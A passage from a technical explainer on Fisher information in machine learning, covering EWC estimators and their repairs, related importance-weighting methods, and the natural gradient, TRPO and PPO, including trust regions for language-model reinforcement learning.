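where $M$ is the number of mini-batches $\mathcal B$. Positive and negative gradients cancel inside the bracket before the squaring. Near a minimum the gradients average to roughly zero, so with $b$ independent examples per batch the squared sum is about $b$ times the typical squared gradient. If the code averages over the batch, as PyTorch loss functions do by default, the result is instead about $b$ times too small. Van de Ven found this version in two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL,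 and suspects that it is the most widely used of the five.

### How much the choice matters

Van de Ven ran EWC with each estimator on two standard benchmarks, Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Each benchmark divides a ten-class image dataset into five two-class tasks. The network had a separate output layer for each task and trained for 2,000 steps per task. The table gives the final accuracy at each estimator's best $\lambda$, averaged over 30 random seeds.

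| Estimator | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%, standard error) | Training time, CIFAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 (0.65) | 972 |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 98.93 | 84.57 (0.72) | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 | 83.77 (0.72) | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 (0.77) | 817 |
| Batched, 128 per batch | 99.11 | 83.38 (0.66) | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.41 | 69.53 (1.34) | 627 |

All the estimators do far better than no penalty. They are indistinguishable on the easier benchmark, and on CIFAR-10 the exact Fisher leads the empirical one by 1.6 points. Van de Ven regards this as a substantial advantage, but the gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so the ranking is suggestive at best. Using only 500 inputs comes within 0.4 points of the full calculation and adds 41 seconds to training instead of 345. When computing time is short, using fewer inputs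 is better than approximating the inner average.

The estimators differ much more in the penalty strength they need. On Split MNIST, the best $\lambda$ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one, as one would expect if the code averages gradients within a batch and so makes the Fisher too small. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another paper is therefore meaningless unless the estimator matches too. For example, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a value of 400 for Atari and computed each game's Fisher from 100 mini-batches of replayed experience, each with 32 steps. Averaging the gradients within each mini-batch before squaring could shrink the result by a factor of about 32, and it is unclear from their description whether they did so. A study can also make EWC look bad by trying too narrow a range of $\lambda$ for its estimator. Wiest avoids part of the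 problem by rescaling every set of importance values to an average of 1 before comparing methods, which leaves only the differences between weights.

### Why well-learned examples get little protection

Even the exact Fisher has a weakness that better sampling cannot remove. In a classifier, or a policy with discrete actions, the last layer produces a number $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the loss $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class, is

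$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-y_k ,$$

with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every weight in the network receives its gradient through these differences. As the model becomes confident and correct, $p_c$ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and all the differences vanish. EWC computes the Fisher at the end of training, when this is true of most examples.

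Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify vanishing importance as the main reason for EWC's weak results. They average over recorded labels, so their analysis strictly applies only to the empirical Fisher. Importance also vanishes in the exact Fisher, but more slowly. If the correct class has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the importance of its logit is $\varepsilon^2$ in the empirical Fisher and $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ in the exact one. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, these are one millionth and about one thousandth.

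A small Fisher value correctly measures the effect of a small change in the weights. But EWC also uses it to estimate the effect of large changes, and an unprotected weight can move a long way during the next task. In the first section's coin-toss example, the quadratic formula estimated the effect of such a move at about a sixth of its true value.

#### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang's remedy, EWC-DR ("done right"), reverses the sign of every logit, but only when computing the importance values. The resulting probabilities are $\tilde p_k=e^{-z_k}/\sum_j e^{-z_j}$, and the importance of the weights leading to class $k$ becomes proportional to $(y_k-\tilde p_k)^2$. When the model confidently predicts the correct class $c$, $\tilde p_c$ is close to 0, so that class gets a factor close to 1 instead of close to 0.

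They tested EWC-DR on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages and keep no old images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes in the first task and five in each of the next ten, the final accuracy was 5.8% with EWC and 58.9% with EWC-DR. When they divided the classes evenly into 20 tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 17.2%. They also trained a vision-and-language model on four tasks in turn. By the end, the model trained with EWC had lost 91% of its gain on the second task, compared with 27% for EWC-DR. Both learned the last task equally well.

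The size of these gains partly reflects a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the two libraries in which van de Ven found the batched estimator. Wiest compared the methods on a different image benchmark, ImageNet-R, and found EWC-DR slightly less accurate than ordinary EWC (56.9% versus 59.8%).

The reversal also has the side effect of giving a large factor to a wrong class whose logit is much lower than the rest. With three classes whose logits are 5, 0 and −5, the first being correct, the reversed softmax puts 99% of its probability on the third class. The formula therefore gives that class a factor of 0.99, almost the same as the correct class's. Liu and Chang assume that a single class rarely dominates the reversed softmax, which is more plausible with 100 classes than with the handful of actions that many agents have.

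#### Normalising each example

Wiest's own repair, improved elastic weight consolidation (IEWC), works for any differentiable loss. Let $r$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which for a classifier is the vector of differences $p-y$. If the outputs move by a small $\Delta z$, the loss changes by about $r^\top\Delta z$. EWC with the empirical Fisher penalizes the square of that change, so an example with a tiny $r$ hardly counts. IEWC instead penalizes how far the outputs have moved away from the surface on which the loss keeps its old value. That distance is $r^\top\Delta z/\lVert r\rVert$, in which the length of $r$ cancels. In terms of weight gradients $g_n$, the importance matrix is

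$$M=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{g_ng_n^\top}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant, set in the main experiments to 1% of the median $\lVert r_n\rVert^2$. It prevents division by zero, and it also means that examples fitted far better than the median still lose some of their weight.

In the most careful test, Wiest fixed the protocol in advance, chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data and trained a pretrained image model on ten ImageNet-R tasks in ten different class orders. IEWC reached 66.2% against 64.2% for EWC, a gain of 2.00 points with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 3.07. Training on all ten tasks together gave 82%. Replacing the empirical Fisher with the sampled one gained only 0.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. This fits the argument that the exact Fisher merely slows the loss of importance. The $\lambda$ chosen for both EWC and IEWC was the largest one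 tried, so the test does not show how they compare at their best settings.

IEWC does not improve results on every kind of data. On a sequence of three language tasks, EWC and IEWC performed about equally (a difference of −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 1.3). In a less rigorous comparison, where settings were chosen using the same scores that were reported, IEWC raised a segmentation score from 9% to 47%, but plain IEWC brought no gain in time-series forecasting or image generation. IEWC was also more robust to bad labels. When Wiest flipped a quarter of the labels in a CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy fell from 56% to 28% with EWC and from 60% to 53% with IEWC.

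#### What the repairs would do to a policy

Liu and Chang's experiments cover image classification and vision-and-language tasks, and Wiest's add text, forecasting, segmentation and image generation. Neither paper includes an agent that learns from reward, so how the repairs affect a policy has to be worked out from the formulas. For the two-action policy, with the preferred action as the recorded one, they give these importance values:

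| Method | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| EWC-DR | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| IEWC | 0.99 | 0.99 |

EWC-DR protects a confident decision about four times as strongly as an undecided one, and IEWC protects both equally. Either seems better suited than the Fisher to an agent that has mastered a skill. But while a classifier that is confident in a training label is confident in a correct answer, a policy can be just as confident in a bad action, or in states where the choice of action doesn't affect the reward. EWC-DR would also protect the weights behind those decisions, making the agent slower to learn something better.

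### Noise in the weights of a Breakout player

Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their importance values directly by adding noise to the weights of a DQN trained on a single Atari game and recording how the score fell as the noise grew. They drew new noise at every time step and played ten full games per setting. The published curves are for Breakout, but the researchers saw the same pattern in every game they tried.

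"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compared two ways of adding noise to an agent's weights. One added noise of the same size to every weight, and the other scaled the noise by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher, so weights with smaller Fisher values received more. The scaled noise, which imitates the changes that EWC allows, did less harm. This shows that the diagonal Fisher carries information about which weights an agent depends on.

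A further test restricted the noise to weights that, according to the Fisher, have no effect on the output. This noise lowered the score as much as the noise shaped by the inverse Fisher, although it should have been harmless. Some of the weights that the Fisher estimate treated as irrelevant were therefore important, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their EWC agent scored lower than ten separate networks would have. They describe the fault as underestimating the uncertainty about the weights, which is confusing because an unimportant weight is an uncertain one in the Bayesian derivation. Treating important weights as irrelevant overestimates their uncertainty and makes the Gaussian too wide.

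The diagonal approximation cannot by itself produce a false zero. $F_i$ is an average of squared scores, so it is zero only if the score for weight $i$ was zero in every sample. All the off-diagonal entries for that weight are then zero too, and the weight would also appear irrelevant in the full matrix. More likely causes are that the sampled states missed situations in which the weight matters, or that the noise was too large for a second-order approximation. For example, if a hidden unit is off in every sampled state, its incoming weights have a Fisher value of exactly zero, but a large enough change to them can switch the unit on. More samples would help with the missing situations, but neither more samples nor a fuller matrix would make the approximation valid for large changes.

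### Keeping more than the diagonal

Dropping the off-diagonal entries also causes errors, and can make the penalty too large or too small. In the examples in earlier sections, the diagonal penalty was too large for harmless combinations of changes. It can also be too small for harmful ones. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of $n$ weights. If each weight moves by $\delta$, the sum moves by $n\delta$ and the true penalty is proportional to $n^2\delta^2$. The diagonal penalty adds up the $n$ changes separately, which gives $n\delta^2$ instead and is too small by a factor of $n$.

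#### Kronecker factors

A full matrix is out of the question for a large network, but the structure of a layer permits a compromise. Let a layer multiply its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's result. The gradient for $W$ is then the outer product $\delta a^\top$, and one example's contribution to the layer's block of the Fisher is the Kronecker product of two small matrices, $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$. The approximation averages each of them over the data separately, giving $Q$ and $H$, and treats their product as the average of the products. For a change $\Delta W$ the penalty is

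$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W^\top H\,\Delta W\,Q\big).$$

A layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs has 160,000 weights, so its full block of the Fisher matrix would have 25.6 billion entries. The two Kronecker factors that approximate this block have 320,000 entries in total. The approximation still omits interactions between different layers.

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) reported the previous section's result on 50 permuted-digit tasks in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. They also used $\lambda$ to test the approximation. In their notation, a perfect approximation of the posterior would need $\lambda=1$. The best value on the permuted digits was 3, so the penalty as derived was somewhat too weak. At $\lambda=3$, the network with Kronecker factors did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. With a diagonal matrix,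 they found no value of $\lambda$ that gave this balance.

In a second experiment, Ritter and colleagues trained a network on five image datasets, from handwritten digits to colour photographs. With separate penalties for each task, the diagonal version (ordinary EWC) finished with an average accuracy of 83.0% and the Kronecker version with 85.3%. The two were practically equal on the first three datasets, but the Kronecker version reached 85.8% on the fourth, compared with 79.8% for the diagonal, and 58.8% on the fifth, compared with 53.3%. So the diagonal penalty retained the early tasks well enough but left too little freedom to learn the later ones, as one would expect if it blocks harmless combinations of changes.

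Schwarz and colleagues worried that an old Fisher goes out of date once the anchor moves. Ritter and colleagues tried recomputing the curvature of every old task at the newest weights, which requires the old data, and performance on the permuted digits hardly changed. At least in that setting, leaving out interactions between weights was a far bigger problem than using stale estimates. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the same pair of approximations to large pretrained models in which only a small set of weights is trained.

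#### A single direction

In some models, a single direction in weight space accounts for most of the Fisher. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. When a picture is mostly noise, the right output is close to a scaled copy of the input. The network's remaining error is then much the same for every picture, so the gradients of different examples point along nearly the same line. In a model small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory, the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher was typically ten to a hundred times the next. The diagonal approximation had a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros.

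Their penalty keeps only the direction of the average gradient $\mu$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu^\top(\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(\mu^\top g)^2\big]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}.$$

The rank-1 penalty takes no more memory than a diagonal one, but on its own it was no better at preventing forgetting. It did better when the network also rehearsed on images generated by its predecessor. On a sequence of 20 ImageNet tasks, rehearsal alone gave an average FID of 69.0 (a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better). Adding the diagonal penalty raised it to 73.8, and adding the rank-1 penalty lowered it to 48.5. The diagonal penalty made the average worse than rehearsal alone on all four datasets tested. Wang and colleagues argue that a penalty of this kind needs a nearby solution that suits all the tasks, and that rehearsal leads the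 network to one.

This shortcut does not work for policies. As the first section showed, a policy's score averaged over its own actions is zero at any setting of the weights, so there is no average direction to store. One would have to compute the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix instead, and whether a few of them are enough depends on the agent.

### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

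Two other methods use the same kind of quadratic penalty as EWC but obtain the importance values without mentioning the Fisher. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced Synaptic Intelligence in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). It keeps a running account during training of how much each weight has contributed to reducing the loss. At every step it adds the product of the weight's gradient and its movement, with the sign reversed, and at the end it divides by the square of the total distance moved:

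$$\omega_i=\frac{\max\big(0,\,-\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t)\big)}{\big(\theta_i(T)-\theta_i(0)\big)^2+\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is a small constant. EWC looks only at the end point of training, whereas this sum covers the whole path and needs no extra pass through the data.

Memory Aware Synapses (Aljundi et al., 2018) measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to it. One version uses the average absolute value of the derivative of $\lVert p(x)\rVert^2$ with respect to the weight, where $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The method needs inputs but no labels.

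Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed that both methods approximately compute the square root of the diagonal Fisher. Synaptic Intelligence does so by accident. It should multiply each step by the true gradient $g$, but it uses the mini-batch gradient $g+\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is noise, and this same gradient determined the step. With plain gradient descent the product is therefore proportional to $(g+\sigma)^2$, which on average exceeds the intended $g^2$ by the variance of the noise. In Benzing's measurements this excess was five to six times as large as the intended part. Near a minimum, where $g$ is small, the variance of the gradient is essentially the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The square root comes from Adam, the usual optimizer, which divides each step by the root of a running average of squared gradients.

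Benzing tested this explanation with modified versions of Synaptic Intelligence. A version that used independent mini-batches for the step and the gradient, and so tracked the loss properly, scored 72.5% on a sequence of CIFAR tasks, compared with 74.4% for the original. A version that kept only the noise scored 75.1%, although by the method's stated rationale it should have been useless. If the explanation is right, large mini-batches should also harm Synaptic Intelligence, because they average the noise away. With 2,048 examples per batch, its accuracy fell to 70.0%. Benzing's own variant, Second-Order Synapses, which is designed to estimate the square root of the Fisher and uses a more accurate approximation for large batches, scored 74.4%.

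When a prediction is confident, the derivative of $\lVert p\rVert^2$ is roughly proportional to the score of the predicted class, so Memory Aware Synapses averages the absolute value of the score, while the Fisher averages its square. For normally distributed noise, the mean absolute value is about 0.8 times the root mean square, so the method's importance values should be roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher. Benzing found correlations between the two of about 0.9 on permuted digits and almost 1 on CIFAR.

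Taking the square root compresses the range of importance values. Between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the Fisher of the two-action policy falls by a factor of 25 and its square root by a factor of 5, so the square root gives a well-learned skill relatively more protection. This made little difference in Benzing's tests. On CIFAR, the scores were 73.1% with the Fisher, 73.5% with its square root and 73.7% with Memory Aware Synapses.

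Other comparisons disagree about whether Memory Aware Synapses outperforms EWC. In one of Liu and Chang's CIFAR-100 tests it reached 35% against 15% for EWC, but in Wiest's ImageNet-R test it reached 46% against 64%. This may be partly because the name covers two methods. Benzing notes that the published code appears to use logits instead of probabilities, and Liu and Chang analyse that version. Logits have no lower limit, so a class to which the model assigns almost no probability can have a large negative logit, and the method then protects the weights that affect it more strongly than necessary.

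## Fisher information in natural gradients, TRPO and PPO

Reinforcement learning researchers used Fisher information to choose the direction and size of each training step fifteen years before EWC. The methods that grew out of this work limit how far the policy may move in one update. This limit does not by itself prevent forgetting, because it applies to each update separately, and many small updates can move the policy arbitrarily far from its old behaviour.

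### Equal steps in weights, unequal steps in behaviour

The basic policy gradient method moves the weights by $\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the expected reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the earlier two-action policy, with a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the expected reward is $p$ and its gradient is $p(1-p)$. At the same learning rate, the weight therefore moves 25 times further at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.99$. The resulting change in behaviour, measured by the KL divergence $\tfrac12F d^2$ for a weight change $d$, is about 16,000 times larger at $p=0.5$.

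The effect of a gradient step also depends on how the policy is parameterized. Suppose the code stores $w=\theta/10$ and the network uses $\theta=10w$. The network can represent the same policies as before, but the gradient with respect to $w$ is ten times larger and each unit of $w$ moves $\theta$ by ten, so one gradient step changes $\theta$ by 100 times as much. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, traced the problem to the gradient update's inconsistent units, since it sets a change in a weight equal to a multiple of reward per unit of weight.

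### The natural gradient

The plain gradient is the direction that raises reward fastest for a step of given length, with length measured by the sum of squared weight changes. Kakade kept the idea and replaced the length. He measured a step $d$ by $d^\top F d$, which is twice its KL divergence for small steps. The problem is then to maximize $g^\top d$ subject to $\tfrac12 d^\top F d=\delta$. At the maximum, $g$ must be a multiple of $Fd$, and the constraint fixes the multiple:

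$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g .$$

The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. For the two-action policy it equals 1 at every $p$, so learning no longer slows down as the policy becomes more certain. Storing the weight as $w$ no longer makes a difference either, because the factors of ten cancel.

Kakade also showed that if a critic is fitted to the action values by least squares, with the scores as input features, its best-fitting coefficients are exactly the natural gradient, $F^{-1}g$. A natural gradient step therefore pushes the policy towards the action with the highest fitted value, whereas a plain gradient step only favours actions that are better than average.

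An example from the same paper shows how dividing by $F$ affects learning in rarely visited states. An agent can stay in state $i$ for a reward of 1 per step or in state $j$ for a reward of 2, and at first it spends 80% of its time in $i$. The plain gradient weights learning in each state by the time the agent spends there, so the agent learns to stay in $i$ before it learns to stay in $j$. Its share of time in $j$ falls from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$ before it finds the better policy. With a separate weight for each state, the gradient and the Fisher are both proportional to the time spent in that state, so that factor cancels in $F^{-1}g$. The natural gradient found the optimum about ten million times faster. Kakade used exact gradients, whereas an agent learning from samples would have almost no data from a state it visits once in ten million steps.

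On the game Tetris, the natural gradient improved play drastically, while the plain gradient did poorly. On a board half as tall, the plain gradient eventually reached the same game score, so the natural gradient's advantage there was speed. In all these experiments, the policies became nearly deterministic, the gradients of their log-probabilities shrank towards zero, and $F$ became nearly singular. Kakade added about 0.001 to each diagonal entry of $F$ to prevent this. The added constant does not rescale with the weights, which probably explains why learning curves for differently scaled weights did not quite coincide in another of his tests. Kakade attributed the mismatch to the averaging over states, but the averaged Fisher matrix does rescale correctly.

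### Trust region policy optimization

The natural gradient method leaves the step size to the user, as a fixed multiplier on $F^{-1}g$. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, fixed the KL divergence of each update instead. Their method, TRPO, starts from the problem of judging a new policy with data from the old one. Let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action, its value minus the average value of the state. The surrogate objective reweights the old policy's actions by how much more likely the new policy makes them:

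$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r(\theta)\,A(s,a)\big],\qquad r(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} .$$

This corrects for the change in actions but not for the change in which states the new policy visits. The surrogate has the right gradient at the old weights and becomes less reliable further from them.

Schulman and colleagues bounded the surrogate's error by proving that the true improvement is at least the surrogate's improvement, both summed over discounted time, minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any state. Here $C=4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. An algorithm that maximized this lower bound could never make the policy worse. But with $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is $39{,}600\,A_{\max}$, so a KL divergence of 0.01 subtracts $396\,A_{\max}$ from the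 bound, while the surrogate can rise by at most $100\,A_{\max}$. The guarantee therefore covers only far smaller steps than TRPO takes, so the theorem motivates TRPO but does not guarantee its behaviour. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, and they replace it with a hard limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence, averaged over the states the old policy visited.

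One update goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy, collect a batch of states and actions, and estimate the advantages.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the surrogate.
3. Solve $Fx=g$ approximately, which gives the natural gradient $x$.
4. Scale it to $\beta x$ with $\beta=\sqrt{2\delta/x^\top Fx}$, so that the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of exactly $\delta$.
5. Measure the real surrogate and the real KL divergence on the batch, and shrink the step until the surrogate has improved and the divergence is within the limit.

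The third step looks impossible for a large network. TRPO's Atari policy had 33,500 weights, so its Fisher has 1.1 billion entries. But the conjugate gradient algorithm can solve $Fx=g$ without the matrix, as long as it can obtain the product $Fv$ for any vector $v$. Since $F$ is an average of outer products of scores $u$,

$$Fv=\mathbb E\big[u\,(u^\top v)\big],$$

and each term needs only a dot product and a multiplication. The algorithm improves its solution with one such product per iteration, and Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient. A product costs about as much as a gradient, so ten of them would take over 90% of the computing time. They computed the products on a tenth of the data, which brought the total down to about one extra gradient.

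TRPO uses the exact Fisher information matrix for the states in its batch, but Schulman and colleagues found that estimating the matrix from only the sampled actions improved the policy at a similar rate.

Schulman and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 in all their experiments. For the two-action policy this allows a step of $\sqrt{0.02/F}$, which is 0.28 at $p=0.5$ and 1.42 at $p=0.99$. From $p=0.5$, an upward step raises $p$ to 0.57, with a true KL divergence of 0.01 to two decimals. The quadratic formula is less accurate at $p=0.99$, where a downward step takes $p$ to 0.96 and the true divergence is 0.017, well over the limit. The line search in the fifth step then shortens the move. Without the line search, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps that ruined the policy.

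"Trust Region Policy Optimization" compared TRPO with the natural gradient on simulated robots, using a search to choose the natural gradient's step size. Both methods did well on the two easier problems, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forward. This supports fixing the KL divergence of each update rather than the Lagrange multiplier. Limiting the largest divergence in any state, as the theory requires, was feasible only on a pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower.

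TRPO's heavy computation has kept it from being used on large models. The textbook-style overview *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the computation for an update grows with policy size, batch size and the number of iterations. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls second-order methods such as TRPO computationally prohibitive at scale.

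### PPO replaces the limit with clipping

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's stability from ordinary gradient descent. They also wanted to make several passes over each batch, where TRPO takes one step and discards the data. Repeated steps on the plain surrogate would push the ratio $r$ far from 1, so PPO removes the reward for doing so:

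$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\min\big(r A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, as the gradient for a single sampled action shows:

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Lowers the ratio |
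| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Raises the ratio | Lowers the ratio |
| Below 0.8 | Raises the ratio | No gradient |

The gradient becomes zero only when the probability ratio has already moved far enough in the direction that increases the objective. If the ratio has moved the other way, the gradient remains and pushes it back.

Schulman and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the surrogate. After each update, it doubles $\beta$ if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halves $\beta$ if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task made the policy far worse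 than random.

PPO computes neither a full nor a diagonal Fisher matrix, and its usual, clipped version does not compute a KL divergence either. OpenAI's user guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that this version has no divergence term in its objective and no constraint. PPO's only connection to the Fisher matrix is that it imitates TRPO.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the clipped version of PPO has the same gradient as the KL-penalized version if each sample has its own penalty coefficient. The coefficient is zero for samples that have a gradient in the table above and $-rA$ for the rest. The two versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five robot tasks. The algebra is correct, but it does not show that clipping limits the divergence. The nonzero coefficient is chosen to cancel the sample's gradient, and it is negative, the opposite of a penalty,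 when the advantage is positive.

### How far PPO really moves the policy

In PPO, the probability ratio of a sampled action can still leave the clipping range, and the policy can change a great deal even when the ratio stays inside it.

Ratios leave the clipping range because all samples share the same weights. Once a sample's own gradient has vanished, the gradients of other samples can still push its ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that the overall gradient did this for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On three of their robot tasks, more than 30% of ratios ended an update outside the range, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task although the upper limit was 1.2. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step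 on a batch is the same as without clipping and can overshoot by any amount.

To illustrate the second gap, suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the agent took the first. An update that changes these to 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001 leaves the sampled action's ratio at 1, but the KL divergence is 1.5 nats, 150 times TRPO's usual limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the sampled action's ratio is bounded, both for policies with three or more actions and for Gaussian policies.

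*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that if the ratio of every action in a state stays within the clipping range, the KL divergence is at most about $\epsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 for the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2. In the two-action policy, raising $p$ from 0.5 to the clipping point of 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.02. Schulman and colleagues measured the same value after PPO's first update on a hopping robot. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that bounded ratios also limit the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and notes that TRPO's theorem rests on this distance rather than on the KL divergence. Both arguments need the ratios to stay bounded, which PPO does not ensure.

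The mean KL divergence nevertheless stays small in well-tuned training. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO, standard PPO, and a bare version of PPO without common implementation additions such as reward scaling and a decaying learning rate. Both versions of PPO consistently broke the ratio limit but kept the mean KL divergence within the range TRPO enforced. The additions also accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO in reward. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that PPO without clipping kept the mean divergence small on eight robot tasks when the learning rate was small enough.

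Other experiments show that clipping matters. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to $\epsilon=0.6$ or removed clipping, ratios and divergences grew much larger and training failed on every task they tried. The learning rate most likely explains the conflicting results, since small enough steps keep the policy close whatever the objective, while clipping restrains it when the steps are larger. Enforcing a limit on the divergence requires measuring it. Wang and colleagues' variant penalizes the KL divergence once it passes a threshold, and it raised the average reward on a walking robot from 3,276 to 4,085. More simply, many current implementations keep the clipping and stop training on a batch when the measured divergence exceeds a limit, according to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

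### Trust regions for language models

When a language model learns from reward, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the vocabulary is the set of actions. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that clipping is poorly suited to so many actions. The total variation distance is half the average of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions, and PPO in effect estimates this average from a single token. If an update makes a rare token a hundred times more likely, so that its probability goes from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is far outside the clipping range, but only about 0.1% of the probability has moved. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, yet the ratio of 0.81 is within the range. For the two-action policy, the second change would give a KL divergence of 0.18 nats, eighteen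 times TRPO's limit. PPO therefore slows learning of rare tokens and allows large changes to common ones.

Rounding errors make this problem worse. Large-scale systems often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch alone makes the ratios of rare tokens vary widely, while the total variation distance hardly changes.

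Their replacement stops the gradient based on an estimate of the divergence at each token, approximated without storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On competition mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model learned faster and more stably with it than with GRPO, a common version of PPO that has no critic. They also rederived TRPO's bound, whose original form becomes infinite without discounting. In one form of the new bound, the error term for a response of $T$ tokens grows as $T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest distance at any token. For 1,000 tokens, this form guarantees nothing unless every distance is below about 0.001. A second form, which uses the average distance, is tighter for long responses.

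Other papers propose similar fixes. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a differentiable projection that puts the new token probabilities back inside a trust region. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but computes the range from a divergence limit, so it varies with the token's probability. None of these methods returns to solving for the natural gradient. They measure divergence directly on the outputs, which takes far less compute than a Fisher calculation over billions of weights.

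### How a trust region differs from EWC

TRPO and EWC use the same quadratic form. Maximizing $g^\top d$ under a limit on $\tfrac12d^\top Fd$ gives the same step as maximizing $g^\top d-\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^\top Fd$ for the right multiplier $\mu$, and EWC's penalty has the form of the second term. The methods differ in the parameters from which they measure change, the states they use to estimate $F$, and how long the restriction lasts.

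| | TRPO | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Policy before the current update | Weights at the end of an old task |
| When the anchor moves | At every update | Only when a task ends, if at all |
| States behind the Fisher | Those the agent has just visited | Those of the old task |
| Form of the Fisher | Full matrix, used through products and never stored | Diagonal, computed once and stored |
| Restriction | Hard limit on a single update | Penalty that lasts through all later training |

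PPO has the same anchor and states as the method in the first column, but it doesn't use the Fisher matrix and replaces the hard limit with clipping.

TRPO can use the full Fisher matrix because it has the relevant states and can compute a new Fisher-vector product whenever it needs one. EWC no longer has the old task's data, so it depends on what it stored. If TRPO's quadratic approximation underestimates the divergence, the line search measures the true divergence and shortens the step. EWC cannot check its own approximation this way without states from the old task.

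EWC and TRPO both let a weight with a small Fisher value move a long way. EWC keeps the old Fisher value after the move, but TRPO recomputes it, so the next TRPO update takes into account whether the weight has become important in the states the agent visits.

### Why small steps do not prevent forgetting

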